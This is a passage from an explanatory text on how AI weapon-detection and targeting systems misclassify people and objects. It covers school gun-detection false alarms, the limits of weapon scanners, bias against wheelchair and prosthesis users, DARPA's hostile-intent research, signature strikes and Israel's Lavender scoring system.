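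In December 2025, ZeroEyes software mistook a student's clarinet for a weapon, and the alert sent a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, into lockdown. Press reports at the time said the student was wearing a military-style costume for a dress-up day and holding the clarinet like a rifle. ZeroEyes staff had seen the image and passed it on, so a human reviewer made the same mistake as the software. The incident also appears in Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*.

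In Baghdad on 12 July 2007, the crews of two US Army Apache helicopters mistook cameras for weapons. They were watching a group of men that included two Reuters employees, the photographer Namir Noor-Eldeen and the driver Saeed Chmagh. The crews took the cameras hanging from the two men's shoulders for rifles. When Noor-Eldeen crouched at the corner of a building and aimed a long lens round it, they took the lens for a rocket-propelled grenade launcher and opened fire. The attack killed both employees and several other people. WikiLeaks published video from one of the helicopters in 2010.

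An Army investigation concluded that the cameras were easy to mistake for weapons from the air. It also reported that soldiers had found rifles and a grenade launcher at the scene, so some of the men probably were armed. That makes the crews' fatal error more understandable, because a man in a group with guns, holding a long dark object at a corner, matched what they expected of an attacker in every way except that the object was a camera.

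Chmagh survived the first burst. The video shows a crew member watching him crawl and urging him to pick up a weapon, apparently because the crew could not justify shooting an unarmed, wounded man. Being unarmed protected him for a few minutes, until a van stopped and its occupants tried to lift him in. The crew reported that the occupants might be collecting bodies and weapons, received permission to fire, and shot again, killing Chmagh and wounding two children in the van.

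The case shows that people can fail to recognise a camera, but not that they make this error as often as software does. Establishing that would require testing both on the same images. In Baltimore County, two groups of people reviewed the same image, and the first forwarded it as a possible gun while the second cancelled the alert.

### What counts as a false alarm

As Matthews explains, the inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring staff dismissed 96% of what the software flagged in Baltimore County. Of the alerts they forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. So for every 10,000 objects the software flagged, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four led to a police notification. Opponents of gun detection often make the broader claim that 99% of Omnilert's alerts in the county were false. The students'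 lawsuit does so, and The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* presents the claim as the inspector general's finding.

Those figures do not give the share of alerts in which the software mistook a harmless object for a gun. Omnilert's *Experts Share the Value of AI Security Technology* says the alerts that staff dismissed included ones about police officers, cadets, stage props and students playing a game called Senior Assassin. In an alert about a police officer's pistol, as in one about the depot guard's rifle, the gun is real but its owner is no threat.

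| What was in the picture | Was there a gun? | Was there a threat? |
|---|---|---|
| Crisp packet | No | No |
| Stage prop | No, but it is meant to look like one | No |
| Police officer's pistol | Yes | No |
| Student's hidden pistol, briefly visible | Yes | Possibly |

A company can therefore correctly report high precision for guns even when very few of the alerts at a school involve threats.

The students' lawyer says there are 12 false positives a day in the county. With the 9,500 cameras given in the inspector general's report, that is about one false alarm per camera every 790 days. Even at this low rate, district staff have to deal with more than 4,000 false alarms a year, for the base-rate reasons given earlier.

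These systems do detect real guns. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) reports that a system in one school district identified six real firearms. ZeroEyes told KTNV (*Las Vegas private school adds AI gun detection technology to campus security*) that it had sent clients about 4,000 alerts so far in 2026, and that more than 160 of them (about 4%) led to police apprehensions. An apprehension need not end in an arrest, and some of the other alerts may have been for lawfully carried guns. Baltimore County officials also say that Omnilert has helped prevent bad outcomes, but their public statement gives no examples.

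None of these figures is an error rate, because they leave out how many harmless people and objects the system examined and how many guns it missed, which usually nobody knows. Neither Omnilert nor ZeroEyes appears to publish a false positive rate or a miss rate for ordinary use in schools. Omnilert claims its software distinguishes guns from phones, hand tools and office objects, but does not say how often. Its website quotes the inspector general, Richard Henry, as saying the system "works 100% of the time". In context, he was praising how it sends possible threats to human reviewers. He could not have meant that it finds every gun, since his office had no list of the guns that students brought to school.

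### Guns the camera never shows

In January 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed Josselin Corea Escalante, aged 16, and then himself. The school had Omnilert under a $1 million contract that the district approved in 2023, but the system raised no alarm before the shooting.

Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, said that the gun was not visible because of the positions of the shooter and the weapon, and that the software had not failed to recognise it. The district gave a similar explanation. Antonyous Henin, a student grazed by a bullet, sued Omnilert and the installer in May 2026, alleging that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how much detection depends on camera placement, lighting, distance and a clear view of the weapon. No court has yet ruled on his claim.

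If Fraser's account is correct, Antioch would not count as an error in a test of the software, because no image of the gun ever reached it. It was still a false negative for the school. The chance that a camera system gives a warning is

P(warning) = P(gun in view) × P(detection if in view).

Suppose a monitored camera shows the gun before the first shot in 40% of attacks, and the software then recognises it 95% of the time. The school would get a warning in 38% of attacks. Perfect software would raise this only to 40%, so better camera coverage would help far more. School systems typically fit the software to only some of a school's cameras, at $100 to $300 per camera a year, according to the Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025).

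More cameras would not reveal a pistol that stays in a bag until the attack begins. A warning at that point may save seconds, which can matter, but the attacker is already armed and inside. David Riedman, who maintains a database of American school shootings, told Ars Technica that he had never seen a shooting in which a lack of notification was the problem. He would rather spend the money on a counsellor for a child in crisis.

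### Scanners and Wi-Fi sensing

Walk-through scanners can detect weapons under clothing. They generate an electromagnetic field, and software analyses how a metal object disturbs it to classify the object as more like a weapon or a phone. More expensive models add cameras and mark the suspicious spot with a red box. A simple hand-held wand responds to any metal, including keys.

| System | Main evidence | Hidden weapons | Typical weakness |
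|---|---|---|---|
| Camera software | Visible shape and grip | Misses them | Objects that look like guns, blind spots |
| Walk-through scanner | Disturbance from metal | Can detect metal ones | Harmless metal, small knives at low sensitivity |
| Wi-Fi sensing | Changes in radio signals | May detect some | Bodies and belongings that change the signal in similar ways |

The extra evidence adds equipment and staffing costs. Maryland's study gives an average of $17,500 for a walk-through detector and $100,000 for one with AI, and an entrance may need two to four members of staff. A scanner also protects only the entrance where it is installed, so at the depot it would help at the gate but not along the fence.

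New York tested scanners made by Evolv in 20 subway stations in the summer of 2024. The police reported 2,749 scans over 30 days, which produced 118 false alarms and found 12 knives but no guns. Knives accounted for about 9% of the 130 alarms, and roughly one scan in 23 gave a false alarm. At that rate, a station that scanned 10,000 passengers a day would have to stop about 430 of them because of false alarms. The police declined to say whether the 12 knives were illegal or were pocket knives that passengers may carry, so some of the people carrying them may have been innocent. The results are also little help in estimating how many weapons the scanners missed, because officers had no reason to search passengers who set off no alarm.

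In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv of overstating in its advertising how well its scanners found weapons and ignored harmless belongings. Evolv settled the case. It had sold its system to Baltimore's city schools in a $5.5 million deal, Parker and Pryce reported in The Baltimore Sun.

Wi-Fi sensing may be able to find hidden weapons without a checkpoint. Radio waves between a transmitter and a receiver bounce off walls, bodies and belongings, which changes the signal's strength and timing. Software can learn which changes tend to accompany a gun. This is difficult because a person's movements also change the signal, as does any other metal object of similar size.

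Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania agreed to help train such a system, Wi-AI, made by CurvePoint, which grew out of Carnegie Mellon University. The school switched it off in 2026 after it repeatedly mistook everyday items for guns, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). Errors are normal during training, so the episode is weak evidence of how a finished version would perform. It does show that a sensor that can detect objects through a rucksack may still be unable to identify them.

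Maryland's study concluded that none of the systems it reviewed could identify weapons with 100% accuracy and that a human must verify every alert. School systems using the technology reported less fear and, in some cases, fewer weapons. National studies of school security found no consistent reduction in threats, fights or victimisation.

### When a tool is also a weapon

Better sensors would resolve many of these errors. Sharper cameras, for example, would help systems tell a crisp packet from a pistol, and more training images would help them recognize clarinets. Neither would show whether a person with a kitchen knife is a cook or an attacker, because both can carry the same knife.

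Whether an object counts as a weapon can depend on how it is used. In Maryland's study, 22 of 24 school systems gave a practical definition of a deadly weapon that covers anything "made, designed, or used" to cause death or serious injury. A rifle meets this definition by design, but a hoe meets it only if somebody uses it to hit another person, and by then a warning is late. A system that flags every object capable of killing would flag most of a farmer's tools, while one that flags only purpose-built weapons would ignore an attacker with an axe. Designers can choose between these errors, but they can't determine from a picture of an axe what its owner plans to do with it.

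A detector can correctly identify a weapon even though the person carrying it isn't a threat. Police, guards and hunters carry guns lawfully, and in some places so do ordinary shoppers. A detector there will correctly report many guns that nobody needs to act on. An operator could set the system to ignore people in a particular uniform, but an attacker can wear the same uniform.

Some attackers carry no weapon that the system could detect. One may drive a lorry through the depot's gate, and another may need only a lighter once he reaches the ammunition. If guards come to treat "no weapon detected" as "no threat", they could become less careful about such people than they were without the camera.

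### The eight entities and what they carry

The depot's rifle camera uses the scores given earlier and a threshold of 0.5. For comparison, suppose each entity also passed through a walk-through scanner.

| Entity | Carried object | Rifle camera | Walk-through scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | None | Ignored | No alarm |
| Child | None | Ignored | No alarm |
| Farmer with a hoe | Hoe with a steel blade | Flagged | Alarm |
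| Wheelchair user | Shopping bag | Ignored | Alarm, from the chair |
| Guard with a failed transponder | Rifle | Flagged | Alarm |
| Intruder with a visible rifle | Rifle | Flagged | Alarm |
| Intruder with a hidden bomb | Bomb under his coat | Ignored | Alarm if the bomb contains enough metal |
| Wounded attacker | None, his rifle lies nearby | Ignored | No alarm |

If the camera controlled a gun, it would hit three targets, only one of them an intruder. Its precision would be 33%, compared with 40% for the gun that fires at people, but it would hit two harmless people instead of three. It would no longer hit the child. It would also miss the man with the bomb, which makes this criterion worse for the guards than simple presence.

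A stricter threshold could spare the farmer but not the guard, who scores slightly higher than the first intruder. The camera correctly identifies the rifles that the guard and the intruder carry, so the system would need information about whose side each man is on to tell them apart.

The scanner would catch the bomber if he walked through it, but he probably won't. The camera won't flag the wounded attacker as long as he lies still with empty hands. If he breaks off a branch and leans on it to limp away, the camera will record a long, straight object beside his body and may score him as high as the farmer.

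## Wheelchairs, prostheses and exoskeletons: bodies the classifier does not expect

Crutches and other worn or assistive devices can cause two kinds of classification error. The software may fail to recognise the user as a person, or it may mistake the device for a weapon, a vehicle or military equipment. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch warns that an autonomous weapon might not detect a civilian with a disability at all, or might classify that civilian as a military target. Failing to recognise someone as a person is dangerous when the weapon is meant to spare people. If the weapon fires at armed people, it may mistake a cane for a rifle and endanger the user even when it correctly recognises them as a person.

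The World Health Organization estimates that 1.3 billion people, about 16% of the world's population, have a disability. Breitegger (2023), in *Disability inclusive international humanitarian law*, writes that the share could be 18 to 30% or more in areas of armed conflict. Most of these people use no device that would change a sensor's reading, so the group at risk of misclassification is smaller, though injuries from mines and shells keep adding to it.

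### How a device changes the reading

A detector learns what people look like from its training images, and few of those show anyone in a wheelchair. The COCO collection has labels for people, chairs and bicycles but none for wheelchairs. CityPersons, a set of street images that researchers use to test pedestrian detectors, gives sitting people a different label from those walking or standing. Its standard test leaves sitting people out of the score, so a detector could miss all of them and still get a perfect result.

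The device also changes the user's size and shape. A person in a wheelchair is about 1.3 metres high, so the depot's camera, which can recognise a standing adult up to about 170 metres away, would recognise a wheelchair user only up to about 130 metres away. From the side, the chair can make the user's outline almost as wide as it is high.

Some radars distinguish pedestrians from vehicles by limb movement. In the earlier radar example, the walker's body shifts the echo by 100 Hz. A foot swinging forward moves about three times as fast as the body, so it shifts the echo by about 300 Hz. A wheelchair user moving at the same speed doesn't produce this leg signal. The top of a rolling wheel moves at twice the speed of the chair and produces a 200 Hz shift, while the point touching the ground produces almost none. A classifier trained to recognize people by their leg movement may therefore label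 the wheelchair user as a small vehicle.

| Sensor | How it could miss the person | How it could misread the device |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | A low, wide outline scores poorly as a person | A metal cane held close to the body resembles a rifle |
| Radar | No swinging legs | A powered chair moves like a small vehicle |
| Thermal camera | A prosthetic leg near air temperature drops out of the outline | A warm motor resembles an engine |
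| Metal detector | Does not look for people | A prosthesis or chair sets off the alarm |
| Pressure plate | Does not look for people | A powered chair and its user can weigh more than two adults |

Metal detectors make the error listed for them in the table every day. The cane entry is a hypothetical example from Human Rights Watch, and the other entries follow from how the sensors work, not from weapons trials.

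Even if software rarely mistakes a cane for a gun, the error can matter because canes are much more common than guns. Suppose one passer-by in 100 uses a cane, one in 100,000 carries a gun, and the software mistakes one cane in 1,000 for a gun. Among 100,000 passers-by, it will raise on average one false alarm over a cane for every person who is carrying a gun.

### Evidence from roads

Nobody appears to have published a test of how well an autonomous weapon recognises people who use wheelchairs or prostheses. The closest substitute is research on how cars detect pedestrians, but it also provides little evidence. *Bias Behind the Wheel*, an audit of eight pedestrian detectors, compared people by gender, age and skin tone, but not by disability.

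In 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, reported on how reflective strips like those on road workers' clothing affect automatic braking. It drove three cars towards a dummy crossing in the dark. Two of the cars did worse when the dummy wore the strips, while the third avoided the dummy in nearly every run. The strips make a person easier for a driver to see, so a buyer can't assume that software will detect people better just because they are more visible to humans.

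The best-known case comes from *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!* (2017), in which Jutta Treviranus describes a friend called Adam, who has cerebral palsy and pushes himself backwards in his wheelchair with his feet. He moves faster than most pedestrians, and his path can look erratic. At intersections, well-meaning strangers may grab the chair, turn it round and push him back onto the pavement. Treviranus, who directs a research centre on inclusive design in Canada, predicted that automated vehicles would also misinterpret his movements, because engineers often remove unusual cases from their data as noise.

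She later reported testing driving models on such a case, and others have retold the result. *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in AVs*, from the American disability-rights law centre DREDF, describes a researcher who showed a model images of a friend who moves this way, a woman in this version. The model failed to recognise her as a person and indicated that the car should proceed through the intersection, where it would have hit her. Human Rights Watch describes what appears to be the same test and adds that more data did not fix the problem, because it only increased the model's confidence that the wheelchair should be moving forwards.

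These versions imply different faults. More pictures of wheelchair users should help if the model did not recognise a person, but could make the error worse if it recognised the wheelchair and predicted the wrong direction. A woman who rolls backwards into the road is facing the pavement, so a model trained only on wheelchairs moving forwards will predict that she is leaving the road.

An old formula for estimating probabilities, the rule of succession, shows how confidence in that prediction could grow. After n wheelchairs, all moving forwards, it puts the probability that the next one will move forwards at

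(n + 1) / (n + 2).

That is 92% after 10 wheelchairs and 99.9% after 1,000. Neural networks don't use this formula, but consistent examples can push them in the same direction.

Human Rights Watch writes that the model "would have used force", which makes the test sound more like a weapons test than it was, because a car that fails to stop has not selected anyone as a target. DREDF calls the evidence on disabled road users anecdotal. That is fair, because the retellings don't include the number of images or the scores from before and after the retraining. The episode is a good reason to test for this failure, but it can't be used to estimate how often the failure happens.

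### Alarms at the airport

Airports provide firmer evidence of the opposite error, mistaking a medical device for a threat. A body scanner sends out radio waves that pass through clothing and bounce off skin and solid objects. Its software marks any place where the reflection does not match its model of a body, which can happen with a prosthetic leg or an insulin pump.

In 2022 the US Government Accountability Office reported that screening technology and practices could lead officers to refer some groups, including passengers with disabilities, for extra checks more often than others. The Transportation Security Administration, which runs the checkpoints, had not collected the referral data needed to measure the difference, and the auditors recommended that it do so. Their report supports the claim that the problem exists, but gives no alarm rate for people with prostheses.

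An average false alarm rate would not show how unevenly the alarms are distributed. New York's subway trial produced about one false alarm in 23 scans. At that rate, a commuter who passed a scanner once a day on 250 days a year would be stopped about 11 times, while one whose artificial leg always set it off would be stopped 250 times. An airport officer can resolve the alarm with a pat-down, but a weapon that acted on the same reading would injure the person before anyone could check.

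### The disability-rights argument

*The risks of autonomous weapons* (2022), an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, argues that such errors would fall on people who are already at greater risk in war. Civilian AI systems work worse for marginalised groups, and soldiers and police already kill people with disabilities who don't respond as expected. Survivors rarely get justice, and diplomats have left disabled people out of the talks on autonomous weapons. The article concludes that these problems would compound one another, so a weapon's mistakes would follow a pattern. It was partly a campaign document, since the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots helped fund it.

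The article's examples of biased software mostly concern race and gender, because researchers have paid less attention to disability. It cites one report that found that people with disabilities made up 30 to 50% of those killed by American police. Another counted 23 people with disabilities who died during Israel's 2014 operation in Gaza, partly because telephone and leaflet warnings reached them less often than they reached others. These deaths are strong evidence of danger from armed humans, but we can learn little from them about whether software would misread a crutch.

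The article concedes that nobody has documented this bias in autonomous weapons, because no one has used them on a large scale, but calls it intellectually dishonest to claim that the bias found in civilian systems would not carry over. Presuming that it would is reasonable for a weapon that recognises people with the same kind of camera and training images as a car, but much less so for a munition that homes in on radar signals.

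Critics could reply that soldiers are biased too. The article answers that humans can be held responsible, but its own example undermines this. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Humans had chosen the target, yet the Pentagon disciplined nobody. The better answer is that a soldier who misjudges Adam, as strangers on the pavement do, still knows that Adam is a person.

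Human Rights Watch argues that software that analyses gait or posture could misclassify someone with Parkinson's disease or cerebral palsy, and that face recognition may work badly for people with Down syndrome. Some systems might also order people to identify themselves, which a deaf person may be unable to do.

The argument has since reached the United Nations talks. In *Disability Rights, Autonomous Weapons, and Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, Howard and Bernasky (2026) object that a General Assembly resolution on military AI lists gender, race and age among the possible effects of biased data but omits disability. They want military AI to meet a specific disability-rights standard, as assessed by disabled people and their organisations. They also quote Gerard Quinn, a former UN rapporteur, who doubted whether an AI weapon could determine if an assistive device makes its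 user a threat. The paper offers no new technical evidence, but a separate disability assessment would produce some.

### Whether better data would solve the problem

For common devices, collecting more pictures of disabled people should be a fairly effective remedy. In 2017 robotics researchers at the University of Freiburg published more than 17,000 images for a hospital robot, with separate labels for people in wheelchairs, on crutches and with walking frames. Driving researchers have found that training on deliberately dangerous scenes improves hazard recognition.

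Representative data is unlikely to fix the error, because people like Adam would still be rare in it. Suppose one pedestrian in 100 uses a wheelchair, and one wheelchair user in 1,000 moves backwards as Adam does. A representative sample of a million pedestrians would include 10,000 wheelchair users but only ten like Adam. A model that got all ten wrong and everyone else right would be 99.999% accurate. Ten times as much data would include 100 people like him, but the proportion would be the same. To help him, engineers would have to include far more people like him than a representative sample contains, which requires knowing beforehand that they exist.

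*The risks of autonomous weapons* repeats a deeper objection from Meredith Whittaker and colleagues, that datasets depend on fixed categories and disability does not fit neatly into them. Human Rights Watch adds that a disability can change over time or appear only in certain surroundings. This objection is strong against software that tries to decide who is disabled, but weaker against a person detector, which only has to detect that a human is there, whatever the reason they are sitting down.

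Labels can also be wrong in ways that extra data won't correct. In Colombia, "false positives" are civilians whom soldiers murdered and then reported as enemies killed in combat. A special court has put the possible total at 6,402, and *The risks of autonomous weapons* notes that the victims included deaf people and people with intellectual disabilities. There is no evidence that anyone has trained a weapon on these reports. A model trained on them would learn to classify murdered civilians as combatants, and adding more of the same reports would reinforce the error.

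Human Rights Watch warns that collecting data could mean more surveillance of people who are already marginalised. Testing would also need many volunteers, because each combination of device and setting would need about 300 error-free trials to support a miss rate below 1%. Six kinds of device at three distances, by day and by night, make 36 combinations, or 10,800 trials. In 2017 Treviranus proposed a less demanding check, a public contest in which universities would write tests full of unusual cases and keep them secret so that developers could not train on them.

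Better data would probably reduce the number of missed people substantially, but it would not determine whether someone with a device poses a threat. A cane can be used as a walking aid or a club, and if software learned to treat every wheelchair user as harmless, an attacker could use a wheelchair to avoid being identified as a threat.

### Armour and exoskeletons as signs of a soldier

Some equipment makes its wearer stronger or harder to injure, and a designer might treat it as evidence of a threat. Body armour has some value as evidence. In May 2022 a gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. The store's security guard shot him, but the gunman's armour stopped the bullet. The state then allowed only people in listed occupations to buy body vests.

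Medics, reporters and mine-clearance workers also wear armour where the danger is greatest, so the criterion is weakest in the places where an army would most want to use it. Suppose 80% of attackers wear armour. In a quiet city where one passer-by in 1,000 does, an attacker is 800 times as likely as a passer-by to be wearing it. In a front-line town where one passer-by in five does, an attacker is only four times as likely.

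Armour doesn't determine a person's legal status either. The law of war protects military medics, who often wear the same vests as the soldiers they treat. A surrendering soldier can drop his rifle quickly but may still be wearing his armour when he raises his hands.

Exoskeletons, which are frames or suits that support the wearer's movements, are even harder to classify as military or civilian. In 2018 the US Army paid Lockheed Martin $6.9 million to refine ONYX, a powered leg brace meant to help soldiers carry loads over rough ground. Its technology came from B-Temia, a Canadian company that had developed it for people who have trouble walking because of conditions such as multiple sclerosis. On camera, the motors and braces would look much the same on a soldier as on a patient. A patient who also used two metal crutches might look more heavily equipped than the soldier.

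No public account describes a weapon that selects targets by their exoskeletons, so any error rate for such a weapon would be conjecture. An exoskeleton shows only that the wearer has help with walking or lifting. Soldiers can take theirs off before an attack, but a patient may be unable to walk without one.

Treating a medical device as proof that someone is no longer fighting would be equally wrong. Some Ukrainian soldiers have returned to duty with artificial legs. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the "wounded" and "sick" include people who need medical care because of a disability, but only if they refrain from hostile acts. Although a sensor can detect an artificial leg, it can't detect whether the person needs care, and a single image won't show whether the person is still fighting.

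### The eight entities and their equipment

Both sides in Ukraine use small ground robots, some of which carry explosives. Suppose the depot's army fears an attack by such robots and sets its gun to fire at body armour and small wheeled vehicles. The wheelchair user has a powered chair, and the software's training data included none.

| Entity | What the software detects | Gun's response |
|---|---|---|
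| Deer | Nothing on its list | Spared |
| Child | Nothing on its list | Spared |
| Farmer with a hoe | Nothing on its list | Spared |
| Wheelchair user | Small wheeled vehicle | Struck |
| Guard with a failed transponder | Armour | Struck |
| Intruder with a visible rifle | Armour | Struck |
| Intruder with a hidden bomb | Nothing, his coat covers him | Spared |
| Wounded attacker | Armour | Struck |

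The gun strikes four entities, only one of them an intruder. Its precision is 25%, the same as a gun that fires at everything in the open strip, but unlike that gun it misses the bomber. The wounded attacker is worse off than under the rifle camera. That camera stopped targeting him when he dropped his rifle, but this gun still targets him because he is wearing his vest.

What happens to the wheelchair user depends on both the label and the rule.

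| Rule | Software detects nothing | Software detects a vehicle | Software detects a person in a wheelchair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire at people | Spared | Spared | Struck |
| Fire at anything moving except people | Struck | Struck | Spared |
| Fire at small vehicles | Spared | Struck | Spared |

Her behavior is the same in all nine cases. If the army retrains its software on thousands of pictures of powered wheelchairs, she moves to the last column. That protects her from a gun programmed not to fire at people and from one that targets ground robots, but exposes her to one that fires at people.

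## Behaviour and association: inferring hostile intent

The depot's rifle camera can't distinguish the returning guard from the first intruder, because both are men with rifles. But the guard walks up the patrol route and stops when challenged, while the intruder crawls towards the fence and keeps going. A system that tracks movement could use that difference. It could also use association, meaning whom a person calls, meets or lives with.

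### Hostile acts, hostile intent and membership

The US military's Standing Rules of Engagement (2005) allow self-defence against a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against American forces or the people they protect. Hostile intent is the threat of an imminent use of force. A guard can see a hostile act, such as a man firing at him, but he has to infer intent from conduct. Under these rules "imminent" need not mean immediate, so the signs he relies on may be early and weak.

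Armies also attack people for belonging to an armed group, whether or not they threaten anyone at that moment. Phone contacts are mainly evidence of membership. A fighter asleep at home is a member with no present hostile intent, while a villager about to throw a petrol bomb may not belong to any group. An operator who reads a high membership score as a sign of imminent danger has confused membership with hostile intent.

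### From tracks and contacts to a score

A camera system detects people in each video frame and links the detections into a track, the path one person follows. Software uses the track to calculate features such as speed, distance from the fence and how many evenings the same person came by. Other features come from phone records. A model then weights the features and combines them into a score.

One simple method multiplies likelihood ratios. Suppose one passer-by in 1,000 is an attacker. Compared with other passers-by, attackers are 20 times as likely to have walked past on three evenings in a week, ten times as likely to have phoned a known fighter and five times as likely to leave the road. The odds that a man with all three features is an attacker are

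(1 / 999) × 20 × 10 × 5 ≈ 1,

or a probability of about 50%.

This works only if the features are independent among attackers and among everyone else. If the man's brother is a fighter who lives beside the depot, the visits and the calls have the same cause. If the calls add no information once the visits are known, the combined ratio is 100 and the probability is only 9%. More complex models can learn such overlaps, but they need many confirmed examples of attackers, which armies rarely have.

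### DARPA's plan to provoke a response

A system can also do something to a person and record the reaction. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, built its Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA) programme around this idea. According to DARPA's *URSA*, autonomous systems would identify hostile people in a city before American troops met them, and humans would make the final decision on how to respond.

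In Route Fifty's *Can autonomous systems detect hostile intent?*, Lieutenant Colonel Philip Root, who managed the programme, compared the method to a traffic checkpoint. Soldiers may have 15 seconds to judge whether a van coming at 55 miles per hour is full of explosives or children. They put out a stop sign, then perhaps a flare, and learn about the driver from each response. URSA's drones might likewise tell people that troops were coming and advise them to go indoors. If someone didn't react, a drone could shine a laser on the ground or make a popping noise.

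Route Fifty's *Surveillance that spots suspicious behavior* (2018) gives an example from DARPA. A sensor near a military base detects someone crossing a junction towards the base, away from the usual footpaths. A drone issues a warning through a loudspeaker, and the person runs into a neighbouring building. The person could be an attacker taking cover, but an innocent person following Root's message would have done the same.

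Root was inconsistent about people who stay outside after the warnings. He first said that they "would then have hostile intent", then that they might have a good reason to be there and not be hostile. The second statement is correct, and it greatly weakens the first. He also said that innocent suspects are often the angriest, so a person who throws a rock at a drone may just be having a bad day. He was not convinced that the system would work. The programme took legal and ethical advice from the start, according to Defense One's *Here’s the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* (2019).

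DARPA took the idea into trials. Root counted four contractors in the first phase, although Kitware, a software company that took part, counts three teams. Only Kitware's team, led by the company SoarTech, went on to the second phase, with field tests planned from 2020 to spring 2022. Kitware was to detect people through fixed, airborne and ground-robot cameras, recognise their activities, and re-identify them when they reappeared. Ravenswood Solutions, which supported the trials, supplied 150 role players to act as hostile and harmless people and to react to the system's prompts.

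Neither DARPA nor its contractors appear to have published how often the system judged these people correctly, and no public account shows that the US military adopted it. Even good results would have needed careful interpretation. If all 150 had played harmless people and the system had cleared every one, the 3/n rule would support only the claim that the false positive rate was below about 2%. Role players also act the way scenario writers expect attackers and civilians to act, and they know that nobody will shoot them.

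### A deaf person and three warnings

Root mentioned that someone might fail to respond to a warning because they were deaf or because the street was noisy. Repeating the warning solves the problem of noise but makes things worse for someone who is deaf.

Suppose a drone at the depot gives three spoken warnings. An attacker ignores any one of them 80% of the time. A harmless person who can hear ignores any one 9% of the time, perhaps because a lorry is passing. One harmless person in 100 is deaf and never responds. An ignored warning is then about eight times as likely to come from an attacker as from a harmless person. If all three warnings were ignored, software that multiplied this ratio together once for each warning would get about 526. If one person in 1,000 were an attacker, it would then put the probability of an attack at 34%.

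The correct figure is under 5%. A deaf person fails to respond to the second and third warnings for the same reason as the first, so repeating the warning adds no evidence against them. Repetition does filter out harmless people who just missed a message, so 93% of the harmless people who respond to none of the three warnings are deaf.

Switching to a different kind of warning helps more than repeating the same one. For example, a deaf person can see a laser dot on the path and turn back. But the dot doesn't warn a blind person, and someone who does see it may mistake it for a gun sight and run.

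Warnings can also cause behaviour that looks hostile. The Sociable recounts an incident from American military logs published by WikiLeaks. In June 2005, the driver of a car carrying 11 civilians approached Hurricane Point, a checkpoint in Iraq, ignored hand signals, and accelerated after warning shots. Guards fired at the grill and then at the driver, killing seven people, two of them children. The logs don't include the driver's reason for speeding up, but panic would explain it as well as malice.

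DARPA recognised the problem in another effort, Non-Escalatory Engagement to reduce Dimensionality, which looked for ways that drones and ground robots could test whether someone was a threat without escalating the encounter. It warned that even a spoken hail could change how locals behave and increase false positives. In one example, a robot blocks the view of somebody who is either waiting for a bus or spying on an American installation. Both a spy and someone checking whether the bus was coming would have reason to move to restore their view.

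### Signature strikes

The United States has killed people based on their behaviour, without knowing who they were. In a signature strike, officials select people whose pattern of life, meaning their observed routines, movements and contacts, resembles that of militants. A personality strike targets a known individual. The CIA greatly expanded signature strikes in Pakistan in 2008. Humans watched the drone video and chose the targets, so the strikes weren't autonomous, but a behaviour classifier would use the same kind of criterion.

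The US government never published its list of signatures. In *One Hell of a Killing Machine* (2013), the law professor Kevin Jon Heller collected those that the press had reported and assessed each one separately. He thought that transporting weapons or handling explosives for a militant group could justify treating someone as a target, but that associating with known militants, or being a man of military age in an area of terrorist activity, could not. Unlike the first two, the last two signatures do not describe anything a person does for a side in the war, so they would include many civilians, such as shopkeepers and militants' cousins.

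On 17 March 2011, American missiles killed about 40 people at an outdoor meeting in Datta Khel, in north-west Pakistan. American officials insisted the dead were militants. Residents and Pakistani officials said most were tribal elders and others settling a dispute over a chromite mine, although a few Taliban members were present. Both accounts are consistent with a gathering of men that included some fighters.

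Long observation doesn't necessarily prevent such errors. In January 2015, a strike on an al-Qaeda compound near the Afghan border killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. President Obama said that hundreds of hours of surveillance had given no sign of civilians there. The captors kept the hostages out of sight, so drones couldn't observe their pattern of life.

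The number of wrongful deaths is disputed partly because officials had to classify people after strikes as well as before them. Jo Becker and Scott Shane reported in *The New York Times* in 2012 that the Obama administration's method in effect counted all military-age men in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. If a strike killed ten unidentified men, officials using such a rule would count ten correct decisions, so nearly every false positive among men would be missing from the record.

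In 2016 the US Director of National Intelligence denied using such a rule and reported that, from 2009 to 2015, 473 strikes outside areas of active hostilities killed between 2,372 and 2,581 combatants and between 64 and 116 non-combatants. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit, estimated 380 to 801 civilian deaths over the same period. The government had intelligence that outsiders lacked, while the Bureau used local reports and published its cases for others to check. Both counts include strikes other than signature strikes, and neither separates bystanders from people targeted by mistake, so neither gives an error rate for the signatures.

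### Lavender

Lavender is an Israeli military system that scores people in Gaza. The fullest account is the AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a copy of an investigation by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. The investigation relies on six unnamed intelligence officers who served in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

Lavender reportedly used surveillance data to rate almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The model had learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and searched for them in everyone else. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people. Lavender reportedly only recommended targets, which officers approved and aircraft bombed.

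Nobody has published the real list of features. A 2021 book by the head of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, describes a similar machine and gives examples such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or changing phones or addresses often. None of these is a hostile act or shows that one is imminent.

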